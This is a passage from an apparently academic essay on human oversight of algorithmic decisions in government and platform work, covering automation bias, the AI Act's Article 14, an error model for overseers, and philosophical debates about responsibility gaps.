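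The first premise is demanding, since few tenants could explain the housing benefit regulations even before any software arrived. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* nevertheless identifies a real change in that the people behind an algorithm are hidden by a "curtain". Paper bureaucracies also sorted people into categories, but their officials were visible, and a tenant could at least find out who was handling her file.

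Danaher doesn't recommend removing the systems. They can help an understaffed tax authority find evaders, and careful designers may be able to make them less biased than officials. He examines four ways to keep people involved, from human review to merging people with machines, and doubts that any would be enough alone. Institutions offer a partial answer that requires less of each citizen. A tenant doesn't need to understand a program if a tribunal or an elected council can examine it for her and act on what it finds.

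### Ben Green's proposal

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed the discretion of the human decision-maker and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green reads the experiments on overseers as showing that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. If he is right, the policies do harm, because they make it easier for agencies to adopt poor software and to blame their staff when it goes wrong.

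He finds an example in Detroit, where police arrested a man because facial recognition software misidentified him. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators had been careless, but the chief had chosen to use the system and the companies had chosen to sell it.

Courts can make a similar mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score in sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

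Green's proposal would require an agency to publish a written justification before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. It would rule out some uses from the start because they violate basic rights, however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which depends on rigorous testing, openness about how it works and the harm its mistakes could do. The table applies Green's four combinations of discretion and trustworthiness to the benefit office.

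| | Decision needs little discretion, such as checking income against the limit | Decision needs much discretion, such as judging a "good reason" for a late report |
|---|---|---|
| **Software is trustworthy** | Software decides most or all cases | Caseworkers decide, with help from software only if research shows that it improves their decisions |
| **Software is not trustworthy** | Caseworkers decide, with help from software only if research shows that it improves their decisions | Caseworkers decide alone |

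If people and software are to work together, the agency must show both that the software is accurate and that people can oversee it as planned. Green suggests testing this oversight first with ordinary volunteers, which is cheap, and then with the staff who would do the job. The office could give caseworkers a set of old claims, plant wrong recommendations among them and count how many they catch in four minutes per file. If they caught few, the office couldn't cite the caseworkers' approval as a safeguard. After adopting the software, it would have to keep monitoring their oversight, for instance by checking whether they override the software more often for one ethnic group than for another.

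In the second stage, public review, the agency may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has approved its justification. Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval, after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology. American federal agencies could adapt their existing procedure for publishing draft regulations, inviting comments and responding to them.

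Green's proposal reveals more about who wanted the software, and why, than naming a responsible official does. But it depends on someone classifying the decision correctly. A council that wants faster refusals has an incentive to describe "good reason" as a box-ticking test, and reviewers will catch this only if they know how caseworkers use the rule in practice.

### When software manages workers

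Employers now use software to assign work, rate workers and sometimes dismiss them, a practice known as algorithmic management. For example, a meal-delivery app offers a courier jobs and sets a price for each. It scores her on speed, customers' ratings and how many offers she accepts, and closes her account if her score falls below a threshold. A rule that a person must approve the closure would improve only the last step. Long before that, the app could send her so few offers that she gives up without ever being dismissed.

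The institutional view focuses on the company's choices. Managers decided that refusing a job should lower the courier's score, and the company gains if couriers accept badly paid jobs as a result. She can't bargain with the app, but a union can bargain with the company over how much refusals count. Neither needs to follow every calculation to do this, just as warehouse workers can negotiate the pace of work without knowing how the software plots their routes.

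A Dutch case shows how little a human reviewer may add to an automated decision. Uber closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said its staff had been involved in the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that this involvement was much more than symbolic, so the drivers could rely on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

The European Union has since adopted more specific rules. Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website. Its provisions on automated management protect self-employed couriers as well as employees in most respects. Companies may not process data on workers' emotional states or private conversations, or collect data while they are off duty. The main duties on oversight and dismissal are these:

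- At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated systems' decisions affect workers, and it must involve their representatives.
- It must employ enough people to oversee the systems. They need the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.
- If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or ceasing to use it.
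- Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or take any other decision that harms her as much.
- The worker must receive written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

These rules combine oversight of single decisions with control over the system. They also improve contestability, an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. The phrase about equal harm might help the courier who stops getting offers, if she can prove what happened. But the directive requires less than Green does. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems, but they don't need anyone's approval. They also don't have to show that the overseers they are required to train catch mistakes.

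EU states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The courier needs that national law because she generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If her government is late, the European Commission can take it to court, but in the meantime she has to rely on the GDPR and her country's existing protections. Some states already had related rules. Since 2021, Spain has required companies to tell works councils about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. Spain's rule applies to employers in general, including warehouses with ordinary employees, which the directive doesn't cover.

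California took a narrower approach in September 2026 with a law on firing decisions made only by AI. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025 that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer could get around any rule of this kind, as with Article 22 of the GDPR, by having a manager approve a list of names drawn up by software.

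### Shared responsibility, capture and delay

If everyone involved in a refusal shares responsibility for it, the tenant may find that no one in particular is responsible. Kropp and Renner recognise this danger and offer seven guidelines, including that people must be able to revise a system, its makers must keep validating its data and models, and users must stay able to decide without it. These are sensible, but they don't assign anyone a task, and Kropp and Renner say they are not trying to settle how to organise responsibility.

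Defenders can reply that people who contribute to the same harm need not be equally responsible for it. Each person can answer for what she had the power to change. The supplier answers for hiding a known fault, the head of the office for using the software without testing it, and the caseworker for ignoring a letter in the file. Green would reduce the blame on caseworkers if managers gave them a task that nobody could do well. But his proposed public vote creates a new difficulty, because the head of the office could later claim that the council had approved everything. The written justification helps because it records what the office told the council and what it left out.

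Capture is harder to deal with, because the agency that wants the software writes the justification and the supplier may provide most of the evidence. Green himself describes how 62 civil society organisations asked the European Commission to prohibit certain uses of AI, but the Commission's 2021 proposal permitted most of them, classing them only as "high-risk". Institutions can also cause the harm, as when the Australian government pursued welfare recipients for unlawful debts under the Robodebt scheme. In such a case, a stubborn caseworker may protect people better than the ministry. Some researchers fear a slower decline, called gradual disempowerment, in which institutions come to depend less on people and stop responding to them.

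The usual reply is to have several institutions check one another. An auditor whom the agency can't dismiss, a court, a union with its own expert and a newspaper are unlikely all to be captured at once. The directive moves toward this by making large platforms pay for an expert who assists the workers' representatives. Staff who object also need protection, so an institutional approach shouldn't do away with individual overseers. A vote can't settle everything either, because a majority might approve software that wrongly refuses tenants from a small, unpopular group. Those tenants would need rights that the council can't vote away.

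Public review also takes time, and people who favour the better decider will point to the tenants who lose their rent money to caseworkers' mistakes during a year of hearings. Green's default makes this problem worse when it's unclear whether the software helps, because caseworkers go on deciding alone until research shows that it does. Software also changes often, and a council can't hold a hearing about every update.

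Green limits the full procedure to high-stakes uses, and he notes that rejecting an algorithm doesn't oblige an agency to leave things as they are. The office could simplify its forms or hire more staff. During the review, it could also run the software alongside the caseworkers, without letting it decide, to collect the evidence the council needs. The council could demand a new hearing only when the office changes the software's purpose, its data or its threshold for refusal. Delay is easier to justify when mistakes are hard to undo, so a program that stops rent payments should wait for the full review, while one that only sends grants faster could start after a brief check.

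## Whether a human overseer makes decisions better

An office that didn't want to wait for a public review could start using its software at once and have caseworkers check the recommendations. Much law assumes that such checks work. The GDPR and the Platform Work Directive both rely on human review, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime in the field relies on.

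People who think the better decider should decide would keep an overseer only if she removes more errors than she adds. Green and others who look to institutions doubt that most overseers can do what the law expects of them. For someone who thinks respect for the tenant requires a person to consider every refusal, accuracy is secondary, though it still matters how many tenants lose their rent money as a result.

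*Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) describes how engineers came to share the law's assumption. The builders of early expert systems in the 1960s and 1970s considered people inefficient or inconsistent and tried to keep them out of the process. Public failures followed, including reports of racial bias in the COMPAS risk score. By the mid-2010s, many researchers believed that the best systems would combine a machine's efficiency with a person's judgement.

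### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about operators in automated industrial plants, gives reasons to doubt that a human overseer improves decisions. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. The operator therefore gets the rare, hard cases, but has less practice for them because the machine does the ordinary work that used to keep her knowledge fresh.

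The benefit office's software might settle every claim from a tenant with a steady wage and a standard lease, and send a caseworker the claims that are harder to assess, such as one from a self-employed tenant who sublets a room and moved house in March. The caseworker used to reach such a claim after a morning of easier ones. Now she sees little else, and may have to look up rules she once knew by heart.

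An organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She can't follow its calculations as they happen, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, quotes Bainbridge at length on this irony.

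Monitoring is also tedious. Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. A caseworker who spends four minutes on each file sees fifteen claims an hour. If the software is wrong about one claim in twenty, nearly half of her hours contain no error. If it improves to one in a hundred, about six in seven of her hours contain no error, and she has even less reason to expect one in the next file.

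A caseworker handling a housing claim is under less time pressure than a plant operator, so she can put a file aside and ring the tenant if her manager allows it. "Impossible" is too strong a word for her job, but the better the software gets, the more her job resembles the one Bainbridge described.

### Following the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both beginners and experienced radiologists, even though they could see the mammograms themselves.

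People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement. One person can make both mistakes. For example, a caseworker may accept the software's arithmetic without checking it but distrust all its assessments of tenants she has met.

Some apparent automation bias is really obedience to an employer. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Training on cognitive bias would not have helped advisers whose managers prohibited changes.

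### How many errors an overseer must catch

A simple model shows what an overseer has to achieve. Suppose the software gives a wrong output in a share *e* of claims. The caseworker catches a share *c* of these errors, and she wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs. The errors that remain are those she missed plus those she introduced:

final error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Oversight lowers the error rate only if this is less than *e*, which simplifies to:

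*ce* > *f*(1 − *e*)

A caseworker who seems careful can still make an office's decisions less accurate. Suppose software gets 5 per cent of claims wrong, and the caseworker catches 40 per cent of its errors and wrongly overrides only 3 per cent of its correct outputs. Of every thousand claims, the software gets 50 wrong, and she corrects 20 of these and misses 30. But she also wrongly overrides 28.5 of the 950 it got right, so the error rate rises from 5 to 5.85 per cent.

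The same caseworker would be useful with worse software:

| Software's error rate | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0% | 2.4% | 14.4% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 2.85% | 5.85% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 2.97% | 3.57% |

With these values of *c* and *f*, she improves the result only if the software is wrong more than about 7 per cent of the time. If it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, she would have to be 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, she would have to be 99 times as likely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, accordingly treats human intervention as another source of risk that good oversight must reduce.

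The left side of the inequality is the share of claims on which the caseworker rightly overrides the software, and the right side is the share on which she wrongly overrides it. Oversight therefore reduces errors exactly when more than half of her overrides are right. In the example, only 41 per cent are. An office can measure this percentage by having experts re-examine the overridden claims, without knowing how often the software errs overall.

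The model assumes that the reviewer corrects every error she catches. That is automatic if she can only grant or refuse, but if she has to set an amount, she may replace one wrong figure with another. The model also counts all errors as equally bad. Suppose she reviews only refusals, and corrects 20 wrongful ones but also approves 28.5 payments to people who weren't entitled to them. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is at least one and a half times as bad as an undeserved payment should keep her, even though total errors rise.

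### What the experiments have found

The usual starting point is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did alone and together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, so a *g* of 0.5 means a gap of half a standard deviation.

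On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46 against people alone), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings apply fairly directly to the benefit office.

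One team in the meta-analysis used the same procedure for three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, each with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. With the reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with the AI 69 per cent. With the birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent. Compared with the AI alone, participants introduced four more errors per hundred reviews than they corrected, but they corrected a net seventeen errors per hundred birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which would explain the difference.

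*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which gave some reason to hope that the losses would disappear. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who also conducted that meta-analysis, have since studied generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they combined 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which the earlier study had included. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

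The second figure is less secure because only 171 of the effects came with a measurement of the AI alone. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so neither average predicts what would happen in a particular office. AI agents searched for the studies, selected them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern using different methods and largely different studies, so the loss is unlikely to be an artifact of either analysis.

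A more serious doubt is whether the experiments resemble real oversight. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical work consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to observe how people oversee AI at work. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical participant had a single session of about thirty trials with no practice. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

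When participants got this feedback, human-AI combinations tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure differed reliably from zero. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its outputs, with combinations doing worse without feedback (−0.31) and probably better with it (0.30). None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so some other difference between the studies may explain these results. If feedback does matter, that is a problem for the benefit office, because a caseworker who confirms a wrongful refusal usually hears nothing more about it unless the tenant appeals.

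Explanations alone are evidently a weak remedy for a system's mistakes, and a simple one can make a bad recommendation more convincing. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software recommended the wrong drug and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

### Overseers of discriminatory advice

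Supporters of human oversight often value it more for preventing discrimination than for improving average accuracy. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether oversight has this effect with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

They first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. Each did as many sums as possible in five minutes and took part in a lending game, in which a borrower could keep the money or return some of it. The researchers used the results to train two AI advisers. The "generic" one used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" one ignored both. Each professional then saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some professionals had no advice, some had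 the fair adviser and some had the generic one. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

The professionals largely ignored the advice. Even when an adviser strongly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean the advice had no influence. They followed the fair adviser no more often than the generic one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the latter could lead them to discriminate. The table gives the average result of their choices, in units repaid on a loan of 100 or in sums completed.

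| | Without AI | With AI advice | If they had followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic AI | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without advice, the professionals did no better than chance. The last column probably overstates the AI's performance, because the models were trained on the same applicants they then graded. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge in a peer-reviewed version, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that they did not test the models on separate data.

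The generic adviser had only a weak influence, but it still shifted decisions towards its own biases. Professionals who used it chose fewer Italians. Without AI, professionals had tended to prefer women, but men who used the generic adviser preferred male applicants. For male and female professionals together, the report's summary describes a new bias against women, but its detailed analysis describes only a weaker bias against men. The fair adviser removed the gender bias but left German professionals as biased against Italians as before.

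Human and machine bias can therefore add up instead of cancelling out. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people generally put their employer's interests above their own sense of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override. The experiment involved small sums of money and strangers shown on a screen, so it doesn't show how a bank's staff treat real borrowers. But it is good evidence against the idea that a professional will notice and correct a discriminatory system simply because she makes the final decision.

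### When people and machines do better together

Adding a human overseer improves decisions when she knows something the machine doesn't, such as the cinema-goer's broken leg. She can then catch many errors while overriding few correct outputs. A caseworker gains this advantage by phoning the tenant about her late report, but usually not by rereading records the software has already processed.

Dividing the work also seems to help. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task than where both worked on all of it. This association is only exploratory, and the 2024 study found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance. The finding still suggests that the office could have software check income against the limit and a caseworker judge the excuse for a late report, with neither redoing the other's work.

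The type of task may matter too. The 2024 study found losses when people chose between fixed options and a possible gain when they wrote or designed something. A caseworker who drafts a letter with AI can keep the good sentences and rewrite the rest, but if the AI recommends refusing an application, she can only accept or reject that recommendation.

Another method is to have the human and the software judge each case separately. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and machine judgements has well-documented gains. The office could have a caseworker record her own decision before she sees the software's, and send only the disagreements to a colleague. This protects her from automation bias, but it saves no time on the first reading, and saving time was probably why the office bought the software.

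### Article 14 and the Supervisor's guidance

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Depending on the risk and the system's autonomy, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
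- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Software that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits generally counts as high-risk, so these duties would apply to the benefit office.

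Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

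Besides requiring a human in the loop, Article 14 names automation bias and requires that the human have real power to stop the system. But people who are aware of a bias don't necessarily resist it, and the article sets no test of whether oversight reduces errors. An office could train its caseworkers, install a stop button and still end up with the 5.85 per cent.

The EDPS's 2025 report sets out what an overseer needs, using four conditions from earlier research. The overseer must have the means to intervene, the information to evaluate a decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Employers heavily influence those intentions. Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but many sent them out without proper review because their managers had set targets for volume. The EDPS also recommends that organisations treat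 a system as if it decided alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

In May 2026 the EDPS turned this advice into its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves. It is not a test of legal compliance, and it doesn't bind a municipal office. Its recommendations include a maximum workload per shift for overseers, authority for them to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and regular tests in which someone plants errors and records how many the overseers catch and how fast. It also recommends that organisations record and analyse every override. The EDPS says organisations shouldn't deploy a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly.

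Organisations can use planted errors to measure *c*, the share of errors that overseers catch, which few of them know. Override frequency, another suggested measure, is harder to interpret. The caseworker in the example overrides 4.85 per cent of outputs. A manager might see this as vigilance without knowing that most of those overrides were mistakes. A test should therefore mix planted errors with correct outputs and count how many of the correct ones she changes.

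The checklist also recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with serious effects. Whether this helps depends on how the office combines their answers. Suppose two caseworkers each catch 40 per cent of errors, each wrongly override 3 per cent of correct outputs, and err independently. If either can override the software alone, the final error rate rises to 7.4 per cent. If both must agree, they catch only 16 per cent of errors but wrongly override almost no correct outputs, and the rate falls to 4.3 per cent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the same misleading summary would often fool both. The EDPS calls for a documented procedure to settle disagreements between reviewers, and the value of a second reviewer could depend on that procedure.

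### What would settle the question

The most useful study would take place in a working office and record the software's output before a caseworker could change it. Experts who didn't know whether the software or a caseworker had made each decision would later re-examine the overrides and a sample of the confirmed outputs. If most overrides were right, or if the wrongful refusals caseworkers prevented outweighed the mistakes they added, the duty to have an overseer would be justified for that kind of claim. The office would need to repeat the study whenever the software improved, since an overseer who helps when the software's error rate is 20 per cent may do harm when it is 5 per cent.

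If caseworkers make decisions worse with four minutes per file but improve them with twenty, the workload is at fault, and Article 14's demand for effective oversight would be a reason to change it. If trained people with enough time, regular feedback and freedom to overrule the system still worsened more decisions than they improved, lawmakers who wanted to keep the oversight duty would have to defend it on other grounds, such as respect for the tenant. There is strong evidence against assuming that any person in the loop is a safeguard. There is much less evidence about well-supported overseers, because researchers have seldom studied them.

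Accuracy per claim also doesn't measure whether an overseer notices a recurring fault and stops it, which may be her most valuable contribution. A caseworker who sees that the software is refusing every self-employed tenant, and has the authority to stop it, can prevent many more wrongful refusals than she could by correcting files one at a time. Participants in an experiment with thirty unrelated trials can't discover such a pattern. To find out whether overseers notice these faults, researchers would have to plant one in a test version of the software and see how many weeks pass before someone reports it.

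## Whether machine autonomy leaves no one to answer for harm

If no caseworker notices that the software refuses every self-employed tenant, some families who were entitled to housing benefit will lose their homes. Such a family may want somebody to blame, somebody to pay for what it lost and somebody to explain what happened. People use the word "responsible" for all of these, and also for having caused the harm, but a person can be responsible in one sense and not in another. A driver who faints at the wheel for the first time in her life and hits a cyclist has caused the injury, though nobody should blame her. Her insurer may still have to pay, and the cyclist can reasonably ask her what happened.

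Blame requires that a person did wrong and has no good excuse. Compensation depends on who ought to bear the cost, which the law often decides regardless of fault. The duty to explain usually comes with a role, so a new head of the benefit office has to explain an error that her predecessor allowed. Whether machines create responsibility gaps, in which nobody meets the conditions for having to answer for harm, may therefore depend on whether the family wants someone to blame, compensation or an explanation.

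### Matthias's argument from control

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term. He begins with ordinary products, such as a candle. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual works in the same way. By listing what a machine will do, it passes control, and responsibility with it, from the maker to the user. Nobody can write a complete list for a machine that goes on learning after its sale. The argument that follows from this has three premises and a conclusion:

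1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can sometimes neither predict nor control what it does.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. Some harms that learning machines cause therefore have no one to blame.

In one of Matthias's examples, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, discovers that galloping saves its battery, starts galloping around the apartment and injures a child. Its makers never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Programmers who write every line of a conventional program can find and correct their mistakes, but a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve, so its makers must allow some. Matthias thinks that people will not give up such machines and that law and morality will have to adapt.

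The premise about prediction is ambiguous. Sony could not have known that the dog would hit this child on this day, but it could have known that a toy that changes its own gait will sometimes run into children. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee against errors. In a footnote, he allows that a company might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this a different point, but for many harms it is the main one. We blame a drunk driver for taking the risk even though he doesn't know whom he will hit. The argument is strongest for harms of a kind that even a careful maker had no reason to expect.

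Even then, the argument shows only that nobody is to blame, which also happens without learning machines. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of her own, and society bears the loss. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives a reason to object when nobody is to blame. He imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers had warned that it might choose targets wrongly, its commander had not ordered the attack, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use such weapons. This premise is plausible for deliberate killing, but it would be hard to extend to lifts, because we accept some accidents from useful machines that nobody built to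 hurt people.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several responsibility gaps. The right column applies their four gaps to the benefit office.

| Gap | What is missing | In the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse | The engineers couldn't foresee the payslip fault, and caseworkers couldn't see it in single files |
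| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own actions to one another | A caseworker confirms a refusal and can't tell the tenant why |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to justify what they do to a body that can question them | The council asks why refusals have risen, and the supplier keeps its method secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able to fulfil it | The software team counts closed claims and regards evictions as somebody else's concern |

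Learning software can widen all four gaps, but each can arise without it. Large organisations have long had what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that each person's part seems small. Digital systems add to this problem when they move discretion from caseworkers, whom tenants can meet, to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies that voters cannot remove.

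Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also doubt that one remedy can close every gap. Engineers may be able to explain a system's output to a few specialists months after an accident, but this doesn't help the people who needed to predict that output. Compensation can leave a victim without an explanation, and a rich company may find it cheaper to pay than to change. They propose designing for meaningful human control. This includes the tracing condition, which requires at least one person to understand the system and accept that she may have to answer for it.

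The gaps also affect one another. If the head of the software team had a duty to find out what happens to refused tenants and ignored it, she failed in her active responsibility. Her ignorance was then a fault the family can blame her for, so the culpability gap closes. It remains open only if everyone did what could reasonably be expected.

### Whether there is a gap to worry about

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides the philosophers who replied to Matthias into those who doubt that gaps exist, accept them without much concern, or think they matter. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) is a sceptical reply. Tigard argues, as Danaher summarises him in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that if we can trace a harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine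 is not a fitting target of blame, then nobody is, and it is a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame.

Tigard's dilemma is a good argument against the idea that every harm must have a culprit. It doesn't answer the family's other demands, because the office still owes them an explanation after an inquiry has cleared all its staff. It also doesn't show how to trace a harm in practice. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The benefit office could have both problems. Someone may be to blame without anyone outside the supplier being able to find out who, and the person with the power to correct the software may not be the one whose job is to protect tenants.

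Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), disputes the premise about control. A commander who decides whether to send a robot into a village may control whether people die there, even though she doesn't choose the victims. We usually think about commanders of human soldiers this way, though they can't fully predict what their soldiers will decide. But this control makes her responsible only if she knows roughly what the robot is likely to do. If the manufacturer exaggerated its abilities, she has an excuse, and we have to ask whether the manufacturer is responsible.

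Others accept that responsibility gaps occur but ask why they matter. Peter Königs has challenged pessimists to specify when gaps arise and what is bad about them. Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse even when nobody is at fault, and that people find this acceptable if the builders took all reasonable precautions. On their account, a society may use autonomous machines if it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person low and makes failures as rare as technology allows.

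Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that "as technology allows" lets engineers set the standard. An engineer may honestly believe she did everything that could be expected, while the public, knowing the same facts, would have expected more. They compare this with medical negligence, where courts have moved away from relying only on what other doctors consider reasonable. Builders also have generations of experience with bridges, whereas people still have to work out what precautions are reasonable for a program that changes with every update. Comparing such a program to a bridge therefore assumes we already know which precautions were reasonable, which is what the bereaved are asking.

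### Blame for letting the machine loose

A more direct reply is that people who release a machine they know they can't predict are to blame for the harm it does, even if nobody could have foreseen that particular harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say this of a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians, and of a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci goes further and argues that people who delegate a choice keep all their responsibility for the outcome. Hospital managers who let software divide the budget would, in his view, answer for the division just as if they had made it themselves.

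This reply removes many supposed gaps, because people usually know that a machine can fail when they deploy it. But it works less well when those people have been careful. Suppose an official at the benefit office spends six months testing the software, publishes its known weaknesses and arranges quick appeals. If it then fails in a way that no test suggested, she has done nothing wrong, and blaming her would only discourage others from taking the job. The reply also leaves the degree of blame unclear. If two offices release the same untested program and a family loses its home because of only one of them, both took the same risk, but most people would be angrier with the office that caused the loss. When many people each approved a small part of the system, it may be hard to find anyone who knowingly released the whole. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that blaming developers in this way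 is more controversial, since developers have less say than managers over what a company releases.

### Gaps worth having

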